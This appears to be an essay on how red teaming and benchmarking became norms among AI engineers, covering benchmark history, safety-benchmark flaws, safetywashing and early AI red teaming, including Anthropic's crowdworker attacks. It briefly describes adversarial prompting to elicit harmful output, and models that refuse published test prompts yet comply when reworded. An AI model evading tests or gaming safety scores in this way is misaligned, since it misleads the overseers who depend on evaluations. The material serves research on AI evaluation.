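# How red teaming and benchmarking became professional norms among AI engineers

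## What makes a practice a professional norm

Red teaming and benchmarking are two ways of testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system. In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and search for the system's faults. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. Engineers now expect frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of ability, to do both. Most of that expectation developed before any law required the tests.

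The term "red team" came to AI from computer security, which took it from military war games. In a typical AI exercise, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025), testers learn what the model is not supposed to do and then repeatedly prompt it to do that, changing tactics as they go. For instance, a company might want to know whether strangers can get its social media chatbot to spread false stories. In *Organization Matters*, an interview study by Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), testers described this kind of work. A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, which shows that the model has a weakness. CSET warns that when a company promises to red-team a model for safety, people tend to take this as a promise that the model will be safe.

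ImageNet is a well-known benchmark made up of photographs that people have already labelled. A program has to name what each photograph shows, and its score depends on how often it is right. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) lists ImageNet among the shared tests that let researchers compare results in public, along with GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks.

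"Evaluation" is a broader term for any structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Some evaluations are neither benchmarks nor red teaming. For example, researchers can test whether a model would help an amateur hacker by giving one group of volunteers the model and another only a search engine, then comparing how far each group gets with the same task. In practice people blur these terms, and CSET notes that "red-teaming" is often used for any attempt to measure a model's abilities. Developers usually report the results in a system card, a document published with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards.

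AI engineers, meaning the people who build and test these systems, need no licence or required training, and no professional body can expel them, though some people have proposed licensing. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. They included staff testers, outside contractors, product managers, university researchers and a specialist in crisis management. Their average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience of the work. The sample is small and comes from one country, but a group of surgeons would probably not have such varied backgrounds or so little experience. Unlike a doctor, an AI engineer who skips a required check cannot lose the right to practise. The most the engineer faces is action by an employer or a court, or the disapproval of colleagues. A professional norm works through that disapproval.

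### Norms, habits, policies, standards and laws

A professional norm is a practice that members of an occupation follow because they expect colleagues to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. This definition adapts the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). In her account, a social norm is a rule for a type of situation within a population. Enough people must know that the rule applies, and must prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it too. Some people also need to believe that colleagues might punish or reward them before they will comply. In AI testing, the rule might be "have outsiders test the model", the situation might be the release of a new frontier model, and the population might be the people who build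 such models.

A norm differs from a habit or a personal moral rule in that people prefer to follow it only if others follow it and expect them to. Suppose an engineer would keep testing even if she learned that everyone else had stopped and nobody expected it of her any more. If her reason is that testing saves her trouble later, she has a habit, like Bicchieri's example of brushing one's teeth, which people do whatever their neighbours do. If she thinks it wrong to release an untested system, she is following a moral rule of her own.

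A company policy binds only that company's staff, and management can rewrite it. A technical standard is a document that sets out how to do something. It can go unread for years, and even when a standard is popular, people who ignore it may face no disapproval, since others often adopt a common format only because it is convenient to match everyone else. Laws carry formal sanctions, while the sanctions behind a norm range from gossip and open censure to ostracism. These categories overlap a good deal. A policy may codify what engineers already expected of each other, and a law may later do the same for the whole industry.

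Norms matter most where following the rule means giving something up. Suppose two developers each decide whether to test thoroughly before release, with payoffs from Bicchieri's version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 3 if both test and 1 if neither does. If only one tests, it earns 0 while its rival, first to market, earns 4. A developer that cares only about these payoffs skips the tests whatever its rival does, because 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, so two such developers earn 1 each. A norm follower ranks the outcomes differently. It most prefers that both test, then that neither does, then that only its rival tests, and least prefers to test alone. Two norm followers each do best by matching the other, so it is stable for both to test or for both to skip, and which outcome they reach depends on what each expects of the other. Navaie sees a similar problem in a proposed code of conduct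 for safety research, where whoever adopts the code first is at a disadvantage.

A norm can also exist when hardly anyone follows it. Bicchieri distinguishes people who would follow a rule if their expectations were met from people who actually follow it, and only the first group has to be large for the norm to exist.

### What would count as evidence

Bicchieri's conditions suggest asking, for any testing practice, whether people follow it, expect it of others, and criticise those who do not follow it.

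System cards, contracts with outside testers and published results help show whether people follow a practice, but counting instances is not simple. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI safety, Navaie found that nine seriously discussed their own limitations, while none cited an independent replication, audit or outside red-team study of its central claim. On this evidence, discussing limitations looks like a norm and citing independent checks does not. But a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself, so the zero probably overstates the neglect, and one coder's reading of ten papers can settle little.

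Expectations are harder to observe. Ren and colleagues cite a survey by Schuett and colleagues in which 98% of leading experts agreed, at least somewhat, that companies trying to build human-level AI should assess risks before release and bring in outside auditors and red teams. This is strong evidence of what the experts think companies ought to do, but weaker evidence of a norm, because a norm depends on what people believe about each other. Bicchieri describes a survey of landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s, who all said they would rent an apartment to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. Engineers could likewise all favour testing while each assumes that competitors do not. They could also all doubt a test's value while each assumes that colleagues believe in it.

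If journalists and campaigners criticise a company for skipping tests but engineers elsewhere do not object, the public has an expectation that the profession may not share. If nobody criticises the company, that can mean either that everybody complies or that nobody cares. The most telling case is when a company openly releases a major model without the usual tests, because its own engineers and their peers then either object or do not. Even then, the company may avoid the issue by disputing what kind of situation it is in. Bicchieri describes the Ik, a starving people who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. A developer can similarly escape the expectation of testing, without openly rejecting it, by calling a new model a minor update.

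### Three routes to sameness, and the gap behind it

Companies can end up testing in similar ways even when no norm leads them to. In *The iron cage revisited* (first published in 1983), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell named three processes that make organisations in the same field increasingly similar: coercive, mimetic and normative. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews later research on the idea.

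Coercive pressure comes from whoever has power over the organisation, such as a state or a large customer that buys only from certified suppliers. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. When nobody knows the right way to do something, organisations copy peers that seem successful. Normative pressure comes through professions, whose members learn the same values in training and carry them from one employer to the next. The three can act together. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells the case of WNET, a public television station in New York that DiMaggio and Powell observed during the Reagan administration's budget cuts. The station depended on government money and had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Its consultants, who were spreading a few models of organisation around the country, recommended more control from the top. WNET ended up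 looking like any other broadcaster.

Each pressure could reach AI developers. A government might ask for test results, or a company unsure how much testing is enough might copy the layout of a rival's system card. The professional route is less obvious because AI engineers have little common schooling, so shared values would have to spread through hiring, conferences and published papers. The route also matters for the checklist, because testing that spreads by imitation alone is closer to what Bicchieri calls a descriptive norm, such as a fashion, where people do what others do without feeling obliged to.

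Researchers have found organisations to be less alike than the theory might suggest. Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out that few studies check whether organisations converge, and that the results of those studies conflict. The programmes of American colleges grew more varied as their field matured. One study found that British public bodies largely complied with outside pressure but converged much less on a common practice.

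One reason compliance and real practice can differ is decoupling, a gap between an organisation's stated policy and what it does, or between what it does and the goal the practice is meant to serve. As Boxenbaum and Jonsson explain the original idea, an organisation facing costly or contradictory demands may adopt the structure outsiders want to see and carry on working as before. This can be rational, but it depends on trust, so organisations that decouple try to avoid inspection or at least control it.

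Ren and colleagues apply both forms to red teaming. A company may announce a testing policy and not carry it out, and it has a reason to keep the results private because they might be embarrassing. Or it may test diligently but learn little about real harm, since benchmark scores can shift with the wording of a prompt and miss the errors that matter. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) extends this second criticism, arguing that the field treats benchmark scores as evidence of safety while companies set the standards for judging themselves. The paper does not measure this, although the interviews by Ren and colleagues found organisational obstacles that make red teaming less effective. Checking that tests took place would reveal that a company had skipped them, but not that they were useless. Engineers can sincerely expect one another to run a test, and criticise those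 who skip it, even if the test is poor.

### Ten companies and their thresholds

If each company's willingness to test depends on what others do, small differences between companies can decide whether everyone tests or almost nobody does. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) showed why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, using the example of a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. At that number, the person begins to see more benefits than drawbacks in joining.

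Suppose ten AI companies, A to J, are each deciding whether to pay for outside testing. Company A will pay even if no one else does, so its threshold is 0. Company B will pay once one other company does, C once two do, and so on up to J, which waits for the other nine. In each round, a company pays for testing if its threshold is no higher than the number of companies that paid in the previous round. A starts, which leads B to join in the second round and C in the third. By the tenth round, all ten companies are paying for testing.

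If B instead wants to see two others testing before it pays for its own, A starts as before, but no other company follows, because B and C are both waiting for a second one to start. An observer would probably conclude that the first industry cares about safety and the second does not, even though nine of the ten companies are the same in both.

Average enthusiasm is an equally poor guide to whether a practice will spread. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) describe a group in which everyone would join after one other person, but nobody will go first. The table adds a ten-company version of this case and shows what happens if the first mover later stops for good.

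| Thresholds of the ten companies | Average threshold | Companies testing in the end | After the first mover quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 for all ten | 1.0 | 0 | no first mover |
| 0 for one, 1 for the other nine | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |

Nobody can leave in Granovetter's simplest version, but he noted that departures could produce a "reverse bandwagon", and Macy and Evtushenko allow participants to drop out. Suppose that in the first row A changes owners and stops testing. Each of the nine remaining companies now sees eight others testing. J needs nine, so it stops. Company I then sees only seven and needs eight, so it stops too. The withdrawals continue down the line until only B is left, and it also stops. If J had quit first instead, no other company would have followed, because none of them needed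 nine. In the last row, it takes one company to start the process, but afterwards any one of the ten can leave without causing another to stop.

These results assume that a company needs as many others testing alongside it to continue as it did to start. That may be too pessimistic, since a developer that has hired testers and signed contracts has less reason to stop. If every company in the first row would continue with one fewer company testing alongside it than it needed to start, the others would keep testing after A stopped. If A and B stopped together, though, the rest would still stop, one after another.

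Granovetter also let friends' choices carry more weight than strangers', and a market leader's choice might likewise carry more weight than a minor rival's. In the second row, B would join at once if it gave A's example double weight, and the other eight would follow. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness in individual choices made the group's outcome more predictable, because someone who joins early on a whim can prompt others who would otherwise have waited. But the effect was much stronger in larger groups, and only a handful of companies work at the frontier of AI.

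Testing can spread among companies without anyone thinking it is right. Granovetter stressed that a person's threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does, describes only behaviour. He cited delinquent boys who joined in crimes to avoid losing status, even though most of them thought the crimes were wrong. Ten companies could all be testing for equally unprincipled reasons, so any count of who tests must be accompanied by asking whether testing is expected and whether companies that skip it are criticised.

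A company's decision to test also depends on how many others it believes are testing. If A stopped in secret, the other nine would still believe that all ten were testing and would carry on. Bicchieri suggests that norms about private behaviour may last longer than others because nobody can see who complies, and may then collapse quickly once people learn how many do not. In the first row of the table, learning that A had stopped would be enough to cause such a collapse.

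## Benchmarking, from shared test sets to safety scores, 1980s to 2026

Benchmarking became routine in AI research decades before red teaming did. The first strong push for it came from officials who controlled research funding, although no law required it.

Researchers had shared test data even earlier. In the early 1960s, as Orr and Kang recount in *AI as a Sport* (2024), Highleyman and Kamentsky at Bell Labs asked 50 people to write the alphabet and the ten digits by hand, then transferred the 1,800 characters to punch cards. Highleyman offered to mail copies to anyone for the cost of reproduction and shipping, but warned that the data was an incomplete and temporary standard. Two other researchers, Bledsoe and Browning, had reported that their method read 78.4% of hand-printed characters correctly, but it read only 19.6% of the Bell Labs characters. Bledsoe then trained the method on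 characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, probably the first documented case of keeping training data and test data apart.

Benchmarking became a condition of funding in the mid-1980s. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had given AI laboratories millions of dollars in the 1960s with few conditions, and the results were disappointing. John Pierce of Bell Labs complained that researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". When Charles Wayne, a DARPA manager, resumed funding in 1986, he asked speech and language groups for measured results on common data, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as a neutral examiner. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) says that no other sort of programme could have won American funding at the time. Many researchers disliked the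 evaluations, and some compared them to being back in first grade.

In DiMaggio and Powell's terms, the pressure on these groups was coercive, since DARPA could stop paying them. But some laboratories joined the tests without taking DARPA's money, presumably to compare themselves with their peers. In 1992 DARPA and NIST then began an annual conference with shared text-search tasks. The Linguistic Data Consortium opened the same year to supply researchers with common data, as Cieri, Liberman and colleagues describe in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (2022). Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in papers in their field, computational linguistics, in the early 1990s but had become the norm ten years later.

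### How the common task method works

The linguist Mark Liberman called this arrangement the "common task framework" (Campolo, *State-of-the-Art*, 2025). It is also known as the common task method. The statistician David Donoho breaks it into a public training set, a group of competitors and a scoring referee (cited in Raji, Bender and colleagues, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, 2021).

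In a benchmark for transcribing news broadcasts, the organiser first publishes recordings with correct transcripts as training data, so that no team wins merely by owning better data. It holds back other recordings as a test set. Each team runs its program on these recordings without seeing the correct transcripts, then submits the output. The organiser scores every entry by the same metric and publishes a ranking. For speech, the metric is usually the word error rate, which is the number of words the program got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words actually spoken. A program that makes 12 substitutions, 5 omissions and 3 insertions in a 200-word passage has an error rate of 20/200, or 10%.

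The test set has to stay hidden because a program can memorise its training examples and still fail on new ones. But repeated testing weakens this protection, because a team that submits a hundred versions and keeps the best has partly selected for luck. When Netflix offered $1 million in 2006 to anyone who could improve its film recommendations by 10%, it guarded against this by scoring entries on two test sets, one open to the competitors and one kept private.

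People can settle arguments quickly with a single metric, but they leave out whatever it does not measure. Netflix paid the prize in 2009 but never used the winning entry, which combined 104 algorithms, because its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running it. By then the company had also moved into streaming, where it could observe what customers did and had less need to predict how many stars they would give a film.

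Rankings can also seem more precise than the data justify. Church and Hestness point out that leaderboards rarely show error bars. If a system gets 80% on a test of 500 questions, chance in the selection of questions could easily move its score by 3.5 percentage points in either direction, so a one-point lead means very little.

### Why researchers kept doing it

Benchmarks saved researchers a lot of trouble. Teams that had updated their results twice a year could check their progress every hour. Small laboratories could use data that rich ones had paid to collect. Funders could follow progress without relying on the researchers' own claims.

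Benchmarks also made papers easier to judge. Church and Hestness recall that reviewers in computational linguistics used to favour papers from their own school of thought, and that good benchmark results helped outsiders get past this bias. Church and Hestness welcome the change but worry that it went too far. They fear that reviewers now judge papers more on numbers than on insight, and that the literature is turning into "a giant leaderboard".

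Reporting benchmark scores meets all three tests that Bicchieri's account suggests for a norm. Researchers report the scores, expect them of others and, as reviewers, can reject papers that lack them. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) describes top scores as a form of scientific capital and cites complaints that the need for a record score on an established benchmark keeps new ideas from being published.

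A benchmark can become standard without anyone deciding that it should. Orr and Kang describe how this usually happens. One team picks a dataset, perhaps because it is handy, and builds a successful model. Later teams must use the same data to claim an improvement, and after enough citations the dataset looks like something the field has vetted. A better test then faces the same problem as company B in Granovetter's model, because a score on it is of little use until rivals have reported theirs.

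Koch and colleagues measured how concentrated dataset use had become, using a public catalogue of machine-learning papers. For each task, such as face recognition, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use all the available datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60, equivalent to four datasets with one getting 70% of the use and the others 10% each. Concentration had risen since 2015, though less in language research than elsewhere. Across the whole catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use. In the typical computer-vision task, about 72% of the papers that used a dataset used one made for a different task.

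Some concentration on the same tests is necessary, as Koch and colleagues accept, because results are not comparable otherwise. The record of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs, also supports this concentration. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, which calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", credits ImageNet with supporting real improvements for nearly a decade despite intense competition over the scores.

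Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful, but they question the construct validity of some, meaning the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. DARPA's tests covered narrow jobs such as transcription, so a good score showed roughly how well a system did that job. Researchers came to treat ImageNet and the language collection GLUE as tests of "visual understanding" and "language understanding" in general, which no finite set of examples can represent. Raji and colleagues compare such tests to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world, in rooms such as a "Carrot Room" and a "Tall Hall".

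### Benchmarks in product launches

By the 2020s companies were using benchmark scores to sell models. When Google launched Gemini in 2023, it reported results on more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the best result yet on 30 of them. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the launch announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these, 112 cited at least one benchmark.

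The developers agreed much less about which benchmarks to cite. Of the 231 they cited, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in announcements for only one model. The most popular, a mathematics contest called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. It has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises a score by over three points. Baack and colleagues left out system cards, which have far fewer readers than the announcements but contain many more results, so the full record is probably less fragmented than these figures suggest.

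Developers also disagreed about what the tests measured. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, yet only 53.7% of the announcements that cited it presented it as a test of coding. GPQA Diamond is often presented as a measure of general reasoning, but it contains only chemistry, physics and biology questions. Its creators wrote the questions for research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

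Companies are still expected to publish scores, but these launches lacked most of the safeguards that DARPA had paid for and that had made scores informative. The test questions are often public, the developer usually runs the test itself, and it decides afterwards which scores to advertise. Even two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. OpenAI reported results for 477 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic used 489 for one model and all 500 for later ones, and has averaged its scores over anywhere from 5 to 25 attempts.

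### When the thing measured is harm

Safety benchmarks use the same format to test whether a model will cause harm. They might include requests for help with a crime or questions that invite a bigoted answer, and they measure how often the model responds badly. These responses are harder to score than speech transcripts, which can be checked against what the speaker said. People can reasonably disagree about whether a reply is harmful, and the answer may depend on who is asking and why, since the same explanation of a chemical reaction might help a student or a poisoner.

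Labelling was never as objective as it looked. Church and Hestness note that human judges marking parts of speech agree with each other about as often as they agree with a computer. Disagreement about what counts as harmful goes deeper. Li, Tang and colleagues observe in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) that benchmark makers often respond to disagreement by setting a minimum level of agreement and excluding borderline items. This gives a tidier score, but the excluded items may be the ones where a model most needs good judgement. Some developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed saw disagreement as a fault to fix, while others saw it as a true reflection of how people differ.

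What counts as harmful also changes over time. New slurs and coded phrases keep appearing, so a hate-speech test can go out of date even if nobody has tampered with it.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of safety benchmarks. It reviews 210 of them and compares them with practice in safety engineering, where risk means the likelihood of an accident combined with its severity.

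| What Yu and colleagues found | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Test only for known, predefined risks | 170 | 81% |
| Rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Use a fixed set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Test single exchanges, not conversations | 143 | 68% |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Justify those levels on principle | 14 | 7% |

The authors sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative. Misjudging a few dozen would not change the finding that most safety benchmarks test for familiar problems and count a rude joke and bomb-making instructions as one failure each. Some acknowledgment of uncertainty appears in 94% of the benchmarks, but usually only as a disclaimer.

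A pass rate also does not account for how often people make the request in real life. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each type of request by that type's share of real queries. In one test, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. In a large sample of real chatbot use, self-harm made up 0.05% of queries and sexual content 5.93%. The result is about one bad response in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content, a gap of roughly 800 times. (The paper prints a smaller figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula.) The estimate depends on real requests resembling the test prompts, and it leaves out severity, although one bad answer about self-harm could matter more than many sexual stories.

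### Safetywashing

A safety score can also rise without any work on safety. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues investigated this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to combine each model's results on standard tests of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one ability score. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by ability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, using a correlation in which 1 is a perfect match. If five models finish in the same order on both, except that the top two change places, the correlation is 0.9.

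Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with models' general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its safety scores improve and announce progress on safety, which is the practice the title describes. But scores on some tests of bias and flattery had little correlation with ability, and more capable models looked worse on tests of dangerous knowledge because they knew more.

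A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with a model's ability. A model that knows more probably repeats fewer falsehoods, which benefits its users. But when the correlation is high, outsiders cannot tell from the score whether the developer put any effort into safety, which is often what they want to learn. A developer could easily address much of this objection by publishing the correlation with ability next to the score.

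### Leakage and saturation

Every public benchmark is at risk of leakage, in which test questions end up in a model's training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include published tests. Orr and Kang mention a common training dataset that turned out to contain examples from GLUE. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a 500-question test without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to 50 questions. It will get those 50 right and 60% of the other 450, for a score of 64%, which is enough to overtake a slightly better model that has not seen the answers.

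Similarly, a model can learn to refuse a safety test's published prompts but still comply when someone rewords them. The 89% of safety benchmarks that use fixed data are especially vulnerable to this.

A benchmark becomes saturated when the best systems all score near the top, so it no longer separates them. This now happens quickly. "Humanity's Last Exam" (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a set of very hard academic questions meant to be the last test of its kind, and reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

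As scores approach the top, mistakes in the answer key matter more. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions, so a model that gets full marks on those questions has reproduced the errors. Developers kept using the test. Baack and colleagues found that over 60% of the year's mentions of the exam in launch announcements came after this criticism. That figure does not prove that developers ignored FutureHouse, since about half the year was still to come.

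OpenAI gave up one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, over faults like these. In this benchmark, models try to fix bugs in real software, and automated tests check whether the fixes work. OpenAI had helped create this version, and it was among the ten most popular benchmarks in the 2025 launches. In February 2026 the company said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automated tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

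### Nobody decides when a benchmark is finished

OpenAI could speak only for itself, and Li and colleagues observe that the field has no established norms for when to retire, revise or supplement a benchmark. They contrast this with software libraries, whose maintainers number each version and announce when people should stop using an old one.

Benchmarks were easier to retire when an agency ran the tests. An archived NIST page lists the agency's speech and language tests by date, with Broadcast News Recognition running from 1996 to 1999. After that there was no official score to report. Today's benchmarks are mostly files that anyone can download, and their creators cannot recall the copies. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes a dataset that went offline in June 2019, after an exposé in the *Financial Times*. Researchers kept using copies and derivatives of it in published papers.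 *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) calls a dataset "deprecated" if it remains public but people should no longer use it in practice. Its example is a 1978 collection of Boston house prices, which stays available partly so that researchers can study its social bias.

Old benchmarks do fall out of use. About 72% of those in the 2025 announcements were less than three years old, but that may only mean that developers prefer new tests, including ones that make their latest models look good. Companies also have little reason to announce that a test is no longer useful. A developer that leads on a flawed benchmark would lose a selling point, and one that trails would seem to be making excuses. Researchers have a different reason to keep using old tests, since dropping one breaks the comparison with years of earlier results.

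A benchmark may stay in use even after its own makers issue a replacement. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which created Humanity's Last Exam, have released a refined version with 1,000 questions, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis was publishing scores on it by October 2026. Anthropic still reported a score on the original when it launched Claude Fable 5.2 the following month.

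## How red teaming came to AI from the military and computer security, to early 2023

A benchmark can reveal only the kinds of fault its makers thought to test for. Red teaming is a way to look for the others, and it is much older than AI. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in which blue pieces represented its own troops and red pieces the enemy's (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the same colours in Cold War simulations for the US government, with a red team playing the Soviet Union.

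Some military red teams simulated battles, but others used only arguments to challenge a plan before anyone acted on it. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli analysts had agreed that Arab troop movements were no threat. After the war, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against whatever view prevailed. The US Army later opened a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to question their own side's assumptions.

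The practice entered computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began sending independent teams to look for weaknesses in classified systems. Many people with the right skills were hackers, whom governments and the press tended to treat as criminals. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes how some of them became professionals. In the late 1990s hackers published software flaws on mailing lists to press companies into fixing them, and in 1998 members of a group called L0pht testified to the US Senate about the need for better security. By the early 2010s Google and Facebook were running bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

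### What security teams had built

Security teams developed customs for red teaming over decades. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) describe the main ones and argue that AI testers should adopt them.

Suppose a bank hires a red team. The two sides first agree on rules of engagement, which cover the systems the team may attack, the methods it may not use, its legal protection and what it may later publish. They also choose an adversary, perhaps a criminal gang that wants to empty customers' accounts, and work out the gang's skills, budget and usual methods. The team then attacks as the gang would, exploiting weaknesses in the staff as well as the software. If the easiest way in is to phone the help desk and pose as an employee, the team does that.

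If the team finds a flaw in software that other banks also use, the custom is to tell the software's maker privately, allow time for a fix and only then publish. Security professionals call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It resembles the norms that Bicchieri describes, because each side's restraint depends on what it expects of the other. A hacker who expects a lawsuit has little reason to report a flaw quietly, and a company has little reason to cooperate if it expects its flaws to appear on a mailing list the next day.

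### First attempts with AI, 2016 to 2020

In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, then took it down after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) quotes the company's admission that it had prepared for many types of abuse but made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

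Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018. In October 2020, Microsoft, the research organisation MITRE and 11 others released a public catalogue of the methods adversaries use against AI systems. The catalogue drew on both real attacks and demonstrations by red teams, so this early work stayed close to ordinary computer security.

OpenAI thought hard about how attackers might misuse GPT-2 when it released the model in 2019, though it did not call this red teaming. GPT-2 was a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It therefore released the model in stages, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). The smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), came out in February. Versions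 with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November.

Between releases, OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the larger versions, in some cases under a legal agreement. A group at Cornell University studied whether people fell for machine-written disinformation, and one at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. Researchers at the universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and on detecting the model's output. OpenAI's own staff sorted possible attackers into three tiers: people with little skill, people who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those backed by states. The staff also watched online forums and found no direct misuse, though there was some talk of it, mostly by people who seemed unable to carry it out. This was reassuring only about the lower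 two tiers, since state-backed groups rarely discuss their plans on public forums.

OpenAI also hoped to start a norm of cautious publication. A few others held back, including the makers of a similar model called GROVER, who released it in steps. But students at two universities independently copied GPT-2. One of them decided against publishing after talking to other researchers, while another group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Holding back a model achieves little once someone else who can build one publishes it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the staged release set off a debate, although some researchers kept recommending the tactic.

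### Model cards

At about the same time, a group mostly at Google worked on how to report tests. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) pointed out that makers of electronic parts publish data sheets showing how each part performs under different conditions. Machine learning had no standard stress tests or format for results. Commercial face recognition systems had made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, and people discovered this only after the products were in use.

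They proposed the model card, a document of one or two pages with nine sections. In it, developers state who made the model, what it is for and what it should not be used for, then describe the test data, the metrics and, where possible, the training data. The main requirement is that they report results separately for different groups of people, and for combinations of groups, such as older women, because an average can hide large differences between them. If a program is right about 98% of 900 faces from one group and 68% of 100 faces from another, its overall accuracy is still 95%.

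Mitchell and colleagues gave example cards for two programs, one that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments. They expected cards to become more useful as more developers published them, because users could then compare models. Cards spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, which gives developers an incentive to write them.

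### Manual red teaming with crowdworkers

By 2022 chatbots had become good enough that companies wanted to sell them, and developers began to test them with organised attacks. They tried hiring large numbers of ordinary people to attack the chatbots, asking experts to do it, and using another program.

Anthropic used the first method. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), it recruited 324 Americans through online job platforms and collected 38,961 attacks, compared with about 5,000 in an earlier collection. Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At every turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined. After about four turns, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic used the workers' choices to train another model to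 score replies for harm, then used those scores to make the assistant safer.

The workers did not know which of several models they were attacking. Models that Anthropic had trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, but other types did not. The most resistant type wrote 16 drafts of each reply and kept the least harmful, though it often stayed harmless by being evasive. A simpler safeguard, showing the model examples of good behaviour before the chat began, made almost no difference. This surprised the researchers, because it had done well on a fixed set of test prompts. They suggest that those prompts were less hostile than the ones written by people who could adapt to the model's replies, which is a good reason to red team a model as well as benchmark it.

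The results were much harder to score than a benchmark. Three reviewers rated the success of a sample of 1,000 attacks on the same scale. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.32 for the reviewers and the original attacker together, and rose only to 0.55 when they left out the attacker and reduced the ratings to yes or no. The problem was still current in November 2026, when a paper appeared with the title *What Counts as Attack Success?*

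Only about 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some saved time by reusing a template with a few words changed. Nobody tried to get the model to write malicious code. When a worker asked how to make a bomb, Anthropic could not tell whether the worker knew enough chemistry to judge the answer.

### Automated red teaming

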